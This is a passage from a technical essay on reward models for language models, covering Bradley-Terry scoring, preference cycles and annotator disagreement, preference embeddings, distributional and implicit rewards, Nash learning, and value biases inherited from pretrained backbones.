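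Single scores can also fail when preferences contain no cycles, and the evidence for this is stronger. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry scores predict. Such versions differ in only a few details, and those details decide the vote. A correction with four to six extra parameters roughly halved the error in the odds between related models but barely changed the leaderboard order.

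Language models used as judges produce cycles. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) measured intransitivity of 10.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two preference datasets. But noise alone can produce cycles. If three responses are equally good and a judge picks between each pair at random, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a quarter of such triples look cyclic. That would fit earlier work, cited in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), which found intransitivity more common among items of similar quality.

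Some developers treat cycles as errors. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing cycles improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, and concludes that most observed cycles are noise. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or down-weights comparisons that form cycles. These results suggest that cycles seldom carry useful information, but they don't show how often people's judgements of responses form stable cycles.

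### Two groups and one ranking

Disagreement between annotators is easier to establish, and it is a problem even if every annotator is perfectly consistent. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion they applied, or a passing mood. They prove that the earlier result for equally frequent comparisons still holds with hidden context, so Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their share of wins, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count.

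The paper's motivating example is a chatbot that advises students on college applications and could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The following example adds a third response and some numbers. In it, 60% of the annotators come from high-income families and 40% from low-income families.

| Response | Rank in the high-income group (60%) | Rank in the low-income group (40%) | Average share of comparisons won |
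|---|---|---|---|
| A: essay advice only | 1st | 3rd | 60% |
| B: essay advice and a note on the grant | 2nd | 1st | 70% |
| C: the grant only | 3rd | 2nd | 20% |

Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C every time. B then has the highest average win rate. A Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first and predicts that it will beat A 58% of the time, although it actually does so only 40% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, meaning the option that beats every other option head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first, as it does here.

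If we remove C from the data, A ranks above B. The order of two rewards can therefore depend on which other responses the developer collected. B is arguably the better answer for a mixed public, so the Borda count did no harm in this case. But with only A and B in the data, the majority wins, because a comparison doesn't record how much is at stake for each group. The majority would win even if the note took high-income students a few seconds to read and told low-income students how they could afford college.

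Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always correctly rank responses by average benefit from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. They also show that Bradley-Terry training does recover this ranking if, roughly, hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response. Careless mistakes might meet this condition, but disagreement between two groups with opposed interests doesn't.

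The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the high-income group falsely reported that it preferred C to B, B's average would fall to 40%, and A would come first with 60%.

Pooling annotators' preferences can also create cycles. One annotator might rank three responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each annotator has a clear order, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes the same mechanism in language models, whose choices can mix several orderings.

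Some disagreement among annotators reflects inconsistency rather than different values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis of two RLHF datasets in which removing the annotators who contradicted themselves most reversed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. A reward model trained on the pooled labels cannot distinguish these annotators from a minority who sincerely disagree.

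### What equal scores hide

When two responses have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% preference, but the scores don't show why. The annotators may all have been indifferent, or they may have split into two opposed camps. The two responses may be part of a preference cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The training data may also have contained nothing similar.

The standard loss has no outcome for a tie. Developers can discard ties or count each one as half a win and half a loss. Statisticians have long had better options, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) fitted two of them, the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, to Chatbot Arena votes. The Davidson model gives the outcomes "A wins", "B wins" and "tie" the weights

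e^r(A), e^r(B) and ν · e^((r(A) + r(B)) / 2),

and divides each by their sum to get a probability. The parameter ν sets how common ties are. With ν = 1, two responses with equal scores tie a third of the time, and two responses 3 points apart tie 17.5% of the time. This adds only one parameter and can matter more than elaborate corrections. Most of the improvement that Bakshi and colleagues found in predicting held-out votes came from modelling ties. But in the basic model the chance of a tie still depends only on the score gap, so two paraphrases and two responses that split the public in half get the same prediction if their scores are equal.

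A single score also doesn't show how much each quality contributed to it. The scalar head in the earlier example gives accuracy a weight of 4 and length a weight of 1. A response with 0.8 for accuracy and 0.3 for length scores 3.5, and so does one with 0.5 for accuracy and 1.5 for length. A user who cares only about accuracy can't tell from the scores which response is more accurate.

### Models that read both responses

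The most direct remedy is the unrestricted pair classifier described earlier, also called a pair model. It reads both responses together and returns the log odds that the first is better, and it can predict 70% for all three pairs in the cycle.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to build a model that compares two responses directly. Some developers put a classification head on the last token. Others prompt the model to choose the better of two summaries, and train its output for one chosen token to serve as the log odds. In both designs the prediction depends on the order of the responses, because a model that processes text from left to right has access to the first response while reading the second, but not the reverse. Shuffling the order during training helps, but the paper still describes the output as "highly asymmetric". A developer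 can remove the asymmetry by running the model in both orders and averaging the log odds, which doubles the computation.

Scoring 16 responses separately takes 16 passes through the model, while comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 to compare each pair in both orders.

The extra freedom hasn't clearly improved accuracy. The pair model that Wang and colleagues trained for *HelpSteer2-Preference* did worse than every model that scored responses separately. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists averages on four benchmarks for two 27-billion-parameter models from the AI company DeepSeek, 69.0 for the pair model and 68.6 for the Bradley-Terry model. Without RewardBench, which is known to overlap with training data, the Bradley-Terry model led 64.3 to 62.9.

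### Preference embeddings

Zhang and colleagues keep separate processing but replace the single number with a vector, which they call a preference embedding. In the smallest version each response has two numbers, so A is (a₁, a₂) and B is (b₁, b₂). The log odds that an annotator prefers A to B are

s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping the responses flips the sign of the log odds, so a prediction of 70% always becomes 30%. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model. We can picture each response as an arrow in a plane. The formula then equals the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from A to B. Three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, give log odds of 0.866, or about 70%, for A over B, B over C and C over A. This is almost exactly the cycle that no set of single scores could represent.

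Larger embeddings add up several such planes, and the model weights each plane according to the prompt. With enough planes, they can represent any pattern of preferences among a fixed number of responses. Scoring 16 responses still takes 16 passes through the model, because comparing them afterwards takes only a few multiplications.

Testing this required constructing cycles from the UltraFeedback dataset, which rates each response on several criteria. In one such cycle, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. Preference embeddings predicted 100% of the test pairs correctly, and Bradley-Terry models between 50% and 63%. No ranking can get more than two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so the scalar models were close to their maximum possible accuracy. The test pairs came from the same small datasets as the training pairs, so the experiment shows what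 the architecture can represent but provides little evidence about ordinary data.

Results on ordinary benchmarks are mixed. The table gives average scores for the best embedding size in each case. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures for RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark that mostly tests whether a model can pick the best of four responses.

| Base model | Benchmark | Bradley-Terry | Preference embeddings |
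|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | RewardBench | 74.85 | 82.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | RewardBench | 90.56 | 91.90 |
| Gemma-2B-it | RewardBench 2 | 55.93 | 56.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | RewardBench 2 | 70.10 | 70.08 |

The small model's large gain on RewardBench can't come from representing cycles, because that benchmark has only one pair per prompt and a single score can order any one pair. The gain must come from something else in the training, and it mostly disappears with the stronger base model or the newer benchmark.

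Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B with both types of reward model. They tested the resulting policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4-turbo. The policy trained with 2B preference embeddings won 45.6% of comparisons after three rounds, and the one trained with a 2B Bradley-Terry model won 42.1%. But the preference-embedding policy's answers were 17% longer. After a correction for length, its win rate was 36.1%, compared with 40.0% for the Bradley-Terry policy.

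Huang and colleagues also find that arrows in the plane can't represent a fourth response that is better than all three in the cycle. One arrow beats another only if the other lies less than half a turn ahead of it, so the fourth arrow could beat all three only if they lay within the same half turn. They can't, because they are spaced around the whole circle. More dimensions solve this case, but the researchers prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle has no arrow that beats all its members.

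Their hybrid model adds an ordinary reward to the embedding:

s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + (cyclic part).

If the cyclic part never exceeds 1, a response whose reward is 3 points above the others beats each of them at least 88% of the time. On RewardBench 2, the hybrid scored 57.63 with the Gemma model and 70.95 with the Llama model. The Llama score is only 0.85 above plain Bradley-Terry, and removing a component that the researchers consider important raised one version's score to 71.25, so such differences may be mostly noise. The researchers also stress the hybrid's results on prompts with several equally valid answers, where it got 74.51% and Bradley-Terry got 73.53%. If the test set had 102 prompts, which would fit both figures, the hybrid got one more prompt right than Bradley-Terry.

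### Scores given as distributions

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep one scale but replace the point on it with a distribution, which represents how the score varies with hidden context. In one version the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the other version it outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, and equal scores count as half a win.

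Predicting a distribution of scores for each response lets a developer avoid divisive responses. Suppose X's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while Y's have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 3. Y scores higher than X 57% of the time, but the lowest 1% of Y's scores fall below −4.5, compared with 0.8 for X. A developer who ranks responses by this 1% cutoff will choose X.

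The researchers tried this on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, in which annotators judged one part by helpfulness and the other by harmlessness. The model wasn't told which criterion applied. In the version with means and standard deviations, differences between the means explained 89% of the variation in scores after training on the helpful part and 77% after training on the harmless part, but only 53% after training on both. The drop correctly reflects the absence of the annotators' criterion from the input.

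They also counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. A standard reward model trained on the combined data did so 25.1% of the time. The two models that output distributions did worse when answers were ranked by the mean, at 30.5% and 32.1%. Ranking by the low point of the distribution cut these rates to 20.3% and 13.4%. Ranking this way lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68.4% to 66.4% in the version with means and standard deviations, and left it at 66.2% in the other. The improvement came from the cautious ranking rule, which requires a distribution.

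The ordinal probabilistic reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gets its distribution without a new head. It takes the probabilities that a language model gives to the digits 1 to 9 as its next token and rescales them to add up to 1. The predicted probability that the chosen response wins is

Σₛ p(chosen has rating s) × p(rejected has a rating below s),

and training minimizes the negative logarithm of this sum. An optional step uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to push ratings into the ranges 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3, which gives the scale the fixed meaning that Bradley-Terry scores lack.

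Replacing this loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 10.6% after ordinal training and 5.2% with the quality labels. The original Qwen model had a gap of 26.7%, but it was not trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, so these figures don't show how much the method improves calibration over Bradley-Terry training.

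Distributions over ratings can even represent some cycles. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example with three sets of numbers: {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}. A random number from the first set beats one from the second 5/9 of the time, the second beats the third 5/9 of the time, and the third beats the first 5/9 of the time. An ordinal reward model could give three responses these distributions of ratings. But it averages the ratings to get a reward for each response, and each set averages 5, so all three responses get the same reward and the cycle is lost.

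### Separate heads for separate criteria

A developer who knows the criteria in advance can train a separate output for each. ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, predicts separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness and then combines them. Training these outputs requires annotations for every criterion, which cost more than a single choice between two responses. Each output also may not measure the quality it is named for.

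Separate heads let a developer change the weight given to each head without retraining the backbone, or reject any response that scores badly on safety, however helpful it is. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, a weighted sum of the heads' scores is still a single score. If the weights are the same for every response to a prompt, the resulting preferences are again transitive. In the college example, separate heads for the two groups would preserve their disagreement only if the data recorded each annotator's group.

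### The case for one number, and the case against

A single score takes little compute and always yields a best response. If annotators usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the winner can depend on the procedure. In a knockout where the usually preferred response wins each round, the response that sits out the first round always wins. Standard reinforcement learning also needs a single number to maximize. A single score is a sensible default for ranking responses, because richer models gain little on ordinary benchmarks and it is unclear whether people have stable cyclic preferences.

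*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* replaces reward maximization with a game between two policies, each trained to write the response that annotators prefer. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither policy can gain by changing alone. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) states that the equilibrium policy wins at least 50% of the time against any other policy.

In the 70% cycle, the three responses have equal Bradley-Terry scores, so a policy that always writes A gets as much reward as any other. But a policy that always writes C beats the always-A policy 70% of the time. The equilibrium policy writes each response a third of the time, and no policy using only these responses can beat it more than 50% of the time.

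In the college example, Nash learning and Bradley-Terry training favour different responses. A beats each alternative 60% of the time, so the equilibrium policy always produces A, which the low-income group ranks last. Bradley-Terry training favours B, which nobody ranks last. Nash learning avoids the assumption that preferences fit on one scale, but it follows the majority when one response wins every head-to-head contest. A developer who wants to protect a minority may prefer the Borda count's answer, or may need to measure how much each group stands to gain or lose.

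In practice, game-based training still computes one number per response. The algorithm that Huang and colleagues build on, Self-Play Preference Optimization, draws several responses from the current policy and estimates each one's win rate against that sample. It then raises the probability of responses with high win rates. Unlike the score from a frozen reward model, a response's win rate changes as the policy changes. If the policy mostly writes A, C has the highest win rate, but once the policy mostly writes C, B does. Huang and colleagues therefore prove that their version converges only for the average of all the policies produced during training, not for the last one, which a developer would normally release.

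## How much of the language model remains in the reward model?

Nearly all of the language model remains when preference training begins, because developers replace only the output layer. Much of what the model learned from text still shapes the scores after training.

A reward model's knowledge appears to come largely from its language model. Reward models with a scalar head can rank answers whose wording never appeared in their training data, and their scores differ in predictable ways depending on which language model they started from. But it is too simple to say that a reward model is a classifier only in its training task, because two models with the same backbone, comparisons and loss can learn quite different things if they compute the reward differently.

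### What one comparison teaches about other responses

With a fixed backbone, we can multiply the weight update derived earlier by the hidden representation of any new response. The result is the change that one training step makes to that response's reward, where Δ is again the score gap of the training pair:

learning rate × (1 − σ(Δ)) × h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)).

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to explain how reward models generalise. The first two factors are the same for every new response, and the last product depends on the new response only through its hidden representation.

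In the earlier example with one entry for accuracy and one for length, subtracting B's entries from A's gave 0.3 and −0.3. Suppose an annotator prefers A, and a response C, which is on another subject and shares no words with A, has the entries 0.9 and 0.2. Multiplying C's entries by the corresponding differences and adding the results gives 0.27 − 0.06, or 0.21, so the training step raises C's score. For a response D with the entries 0.2 and 0.9, the result is −0.21, so the step lowers D's score. C has therefore moved up relative to D, although no annotator compared them.

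The product measures direction rather than distance. If the chosen and rejected vectors have the same length, a new response gains reward exactly when its vector is closer to the chosen one. If their lengths differ, a response can gain reward even when its vector is closer to the rejected one. In either case, doubling the length of the new response's vector doubles the change in its reward.

The effect of training on a comparison therefore depends on which responses the backbone represents in similar directions, and the backbone learned most of that from ordinary text. If polite refusals in English and French have similar representations, training on a preference for the English refusal also raises the score of the French one. But if the representations of correct and incorrect proofs don't differ in any consistent direction, no setting of the head's weights can separate them.

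Developers usually train the backbone too, which adds terms to the formula that depend on the network's details. Razin and colleagues derived their results for a fixed backbone but trained all the weights in their experiments, and their predictions still held.

### A reward without a scalar head

Testing what the scalar head contributes requires a second kind of reward model, one that keeps the language model's original output layer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, produces such a model. DPO trains a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and the trained policy itself defines a reward.

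The derivation starts from ordinary RLHF, in which the policy earns a reward r and pays a penalty, with strength β, for drifting from a reference model. The policy that does best under this trade-off gives each response the probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

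The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses. It is the constant that Bradley-Terry training does not determine. The remaining term is β times the log ratio of the trained probability to the reference probability. A model that uses this quantity as its score is an implicit reward model.

Suppose the reference model gives the two words of a short answer probabilities of 0.25 and 0.2, or 0.05 for the whole answer. After training, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, or 0.20 for the whole answer. The ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 1.39, so with β = 0.1 the implicit reward is 0.14. Each word's probability doubled, so each word contributes half of the reward. An implicit reward is a sum over the words of a response, while a scalar head computes the reward from one vector at the end.

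Developers can train explicit and implicit reward models on the same comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so judged by training task, both have the same claim to be called classifiers. The implicit reward model is still a language model, since it can write responses as well as score them, and one might expect it to retain more of what it learned in pretraining.

### Paraphrases

Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen answers that agree, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected answers that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They trained the reward models on 80 prompts, then tested them on paraphrases of the answers, like "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope". They ran the experiment on four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

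The scalar-head and implicit reward models both ranked the original answers perfectly. The scalar-head models also ranked the paraphrases perfectly, but the implicit models had an accuracy of only 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on new ones. Guessing would give 0.5, so the implicit models had learned to rank the paraphrases backwards.

The explanation lies in the output layer. At each position, a language model's probabilities for the next word add up to 1, so raising "sure" after "the answer is" takes probability away from other words that would fit there, including "absolutely". Razin and colleagues give a coefficient for this effect between a word in a new response and a word in a chosen one. If the next-word probabilities are the same at both positions, it is

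(1 if the words are the same, otherwise 0) − p(new word) − p(chosen word) + the sum of all squared probabilities.

Suppose "sure" and "absolutely" each have a probability of 0.4 and a third word has 0.2. The squares of these probabilities add up to 0.36. Training on "sure" then gives "sure" a coefficient of 0.56 and "absolutely" a coefficient of −0.44. The full formula multiplies the coefficient by the product of the hidden representations at the two positions, so training lowers "absolutely" more when the contexts are similar. The signs flip for words in a rejected answer, so lowering "no" tends to raise "nope", and in both cases the paraphrase moves in the wrong direction.

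When responses are one word long and the backbone is fixed, the difference between the chosen and rejected implicit rewards depends only on those two words' rows in the unembedding layer. Training doesn't change the rows of any other words, so two words that never appeared in training keep equal implicit rewards however long training lasts. Accuracy on such pairs is 0.5 because ties count as 0.5. A scalar head has no separate row for each word, and it can rank unseen words correctly if their representations differ in the same direction as those in the training pairs.

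Razin and colleagues also checked whether the backbone contained the necessary information before preference training. In the original language models, they found the direction that separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones by the widest margin. The same direction ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly in the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them in the base models. The original models therefore already linked "yes" with "absolutely", and training only had to fit a scalar head that used this link. This is the most direct support for the claim that a reward model gets its knowledge from the language model, although the test only required telling agreement from disagreement.

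### Ordinary data and unfamiliar subjects

The difference is smaller on real preference data, and on some tests it reverses. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used either 2,000 chat comparisons from UltraFeedback or 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH, a dataset of solutions to math problems. The table gives average pairwise accuracy.

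| Training data | Test data | Scalar head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same responses, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | The same responses in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same responses in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
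| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

On the paraphrased responses, the scalar head did better for every language model and in every run. But its accuracy fell by 6.5 points when only the wording changed, and by 9 to 11 points after translation. Faulty paraphrases can't explain much of the 6.5-point drop, since 39 of the 40 that the researchers checked by hand were sound. The reward therefore depends on more than meaning. Either the model also learns something about wording from its training pairs, or its backbone represents the same content somewhat differently when the wording changes.

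After training on chat data, scalar-head models did little better than chance on the RewardBench mathematics pairs, while implicit reward models reached 73.7%. Both started from the same language models, and so with the same information about mathematics. Training on chat comparisons evidently gave the scalar-head models a scoring direction that is of little use for ranking solutions. A reward model can therefore contain a language model's knowledge of a subject and still give scores that make no use of it. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit reward models do better on mathematics.

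Comparisons of published models usually favour the scalar head. The benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) tests how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences. The implicit reward from Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO ranked 55.4% of the benchmark's pairs correctly. Four scalar-head models of similar size (two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, an older Skywork model and InternLM2-7B-Reward) scored between 61.9% and 70.0%. The models also differ in their training data, so the benchmark can't show how much of the gap comes from the scalar head.

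### Does a good judge have to be a good writer?

Another possible reason implicit reward models rank responses less well is that raising a response's reward also raises its probability. The model therefore seems to have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. If writing them is harder, this could make its rankings worse.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking whether a route is a Hamiltonian cycle is easy, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. Each prompt described a network of ten points. The chosen response was a valid cycle, and the rejected response was an ordering of the points that didn't form one. They trained both kinds of reward model on 1,000 such pairs, starting from Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters.

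The scalar-head models ranked 98.0% of the test pairs correctly, and the implicit reward models ranked 99.3% correctly. But when prompted to produce a cycle, the implicit models failed on every network in the training and test sets.

A model can rank answers perfectly and still almost never write a correct one, because an implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, not on how large it is. Suppose the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts. If training makes every correct answer 2.7 times as likely and leaves the incorrect ones almost unchanged, every correct answer has a reward about β higher than every incorrect one. The ranking is then perfect, but the model still writes a correct answer fewer than three times in a billion attempts. So removing the layer that writes text need not reduce a reward model's ability to judge it.

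The gap also remained when the researchers trained scalar heads on the hidden representations of all the tokens in a response, and when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward. Models that use the probability of a verdict word as their reward also keep the vocabulary layer, yet they handled paraphrases about as well as scalar heads did. The weakness therefore seems to come from scoring the response's own words rather than from the vocabulary layer itself.

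### Values that come with the backbone

If the backbone shapes the scores, two reward models with different backbones should still differ where the comparisons they were both trained on give little guidance. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such differences with questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Because the answer is short, they could score every token in the vocabulary as a complete response and find the highest-scoring one. In earlier work, they had compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

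The new study tested ten leading public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, with 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Scoring the whole vocabulary for every version would have taken too much computation, so the main comparison uses nouns from a dictionary that psychologists compiled for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends".

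For questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The effects were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the difference in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43.

Communion words outnumbered agency words in both families, but by a wider margin in the Gemma-based models. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens from the whole vocabulary, the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

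Comparing the ten public models doesn't isolate the effect of the base model, because they also differ in training data and size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based one has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in the language models before any reward training. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to the dictionary's nouns as answers. Llama again favoured agency and Gemma communion, in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

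They also treated the difference between two language models as an implicit reward, with Gemma as the reference model and Llama as the trained one. The plain log ratio gives huge values to tokens that neither model would ever write, so they multiplied it by the token's average probability:

½(p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. A token that rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log ratio of 6.9 but a weighted score of almost zero. One that rises from 0.2 to 0.6 has a log ratio of only 1.1 and a weighted score of 0.44. On the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size.

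### How much preference data does it take to change them?

To separate the effect of the backbone from that of the data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons, loss and settings for both. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and scored the whole vocabulary with each saved version.

With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the first measurement and narrowed over the next few. It stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training, before it had closed. The models moved toward each other on the words whose scores changed most. The Gemma-based model raised its score for "choice" and lowered it for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its score for "families" and lowered it for "decision".

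The researchers then varied the amount of data, using 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, Unified Feedback. More data reduced the gap, but closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. The choice of dataset made little difference. The preference set in *HelpSteer2-Preference* has only about 7,000 pairs.

Training on 100,000 comparisons doesn't always close the gap. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and 100,000 comparisons didn't bring it level with the other two. A public pair of Llama-based and Gemma-based models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000. However, their developers had kept the language-model output layer and added a training term to preserve the models' ability to write text, which may also have preserved the inherited values.

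The training method could also matter. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Adjusting every weight might change the inherited values faster, so their runs may overstate how much data developers need to change those values.

The one-word questions measure reward where preference data constrain it least, since hardly any annotator compares "Love" with "Freedom" as a complete answer. In terms of the earlier analysis, the training pairs have low connectivity to these responses, so many scoring functions fit the pairs equally well and the backbone largely determines which one training reaches. The experiments can show that inherited differences survive under those conditions, but not how often they change the order of two ordinary answers to a coding question, for which the data contain thousands of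 relevant pairs. The group's earlier work did find the same qualitative patterns in high-scoring answers of several tokens, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to single words.

### Features inside the reward model

The experiments so far compare texts with scores, whereas interpretability research examines the numbers the model computes in between, called hidden representations. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden representation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers call these directions features and name each one by reading the texts in which it is active.

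Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, applied this tool to reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, which they had trained on about 102,000 safety comparisons. Their autoencoder had 16,384 features, with at most 64 active at a time, and took its input from three-quarters of the way through the network. To find features related to safety, they added up each feature's activity over the chosen responses (a⁺) and over the rejected ones (a⁻) and calculated

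s = (a⁺ − a⁻) / (a⁺ + a⁻ + C),

where C is the average total activity of a feature. A feature with totals of 300 and 100, when C is 100, has a score of 0.4. The constant keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores.

They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate features for relevance to safety on a five-point scale, after checking that it gave the same rating as people for more than 80% of 500 features. The 100 features with the largest scores, positive or negative, were mostly rated close to 5, while ratings for 100 random features varied widely. So the reward models represent safety in terms that people can recognise.

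GPT-4o described the top feature as responding to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. Its score is 0.59, though, and by the formula a positive score means the feature is more active in the chosen, supposedly safer, responses. This may be because safe answers often name the harm they refuse to help with. A feature's name can therefore mislead, since the feature can detect a subject without recording whether the response handles it well.

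Shi and colleagues' score also measures association, so a feature that differs between chosen and rejected responses may have no effect on the reward. Finding the feature in a reward model doesn't show whether it came from pretraining or from the comparisons. Determining that would require looking for the same feature in the backbone before preference training. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) addresses whether features affect the reward by building a pretrained autoencoder into the reward model, so that a reader can trace each score to a few features, though the names of those features still need checking.

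### Where the score forms

A scalar head also lets us measure how much each layer contributes to the reward. Each layer of the backbone adds a vector to a running total, and the head computes the reward from the final total. Because the head is linear, the reward is exactly the sum of the layers' separate contributions, plus a constant. Applying the head to the running total after any layer shows what the score would be at that point.

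In *reward-lens*, a preprint accompanying a software library, Nadaf (2026) tracked the score gap between paired responses through the layers of a Skywork reward model and ArmoRM, using about 695 RewardBench pairs for each. Both models have 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. In the Skywork model, the gap first reached half its final size at an average of 90% to 93% of the depth (around the 29th layer), depending on the type of pair. In ArmoRM, the range was 64% to 78%.

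This is consistent with most of the network processing text as a language model would and the last layers turning the result into a reward. But the method can detect a judgement only if it lies along the direction that the head uses. If an earlier layer represented the quality of the response in another direction, and later layers rotated it into the head's direction, the method would still not detect it until those later layers.

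Nadaf's main result is that a component's contribution to the score is a poor guide to its causal effect. He measured the effect by swapping the component's output between the two responses in a pair and running the rest of the network again. The average rank correlation between contributions and effects was −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The contributions add up exactly to the score, but when one component changes, later layers respond and may compensate for the change. These figures come from a single author and two models.

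### Do labelled heads measure what their names claim?

ArmoRM seems easier to interpret because each of its 19 heads has a name. A small network sets the weight of each head based on the prompt. A developer can see, for example, that a response lost points mainly on safety, but that explanation is right only if the safety head measures safety.

High accuracy for the combined reward doesn't settle this, since a good weighting can make up for poor individual heads. Showing that a linear classifier can predict a head's score from the hidden representation doesn't help either, because the head already calculates its score from that representation with a linear formula.

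Ordinary comparisons are a poor test too. An annotator may prefer a response because it is clearer, even though it is slightly less safe, and a perfect safety head would disagree with that choice. In other pairs, the chosen response is better in every respect, so any head that measures general quality would rank them correctly. The same head's measured accuracy can therefore vary widely between datasets.

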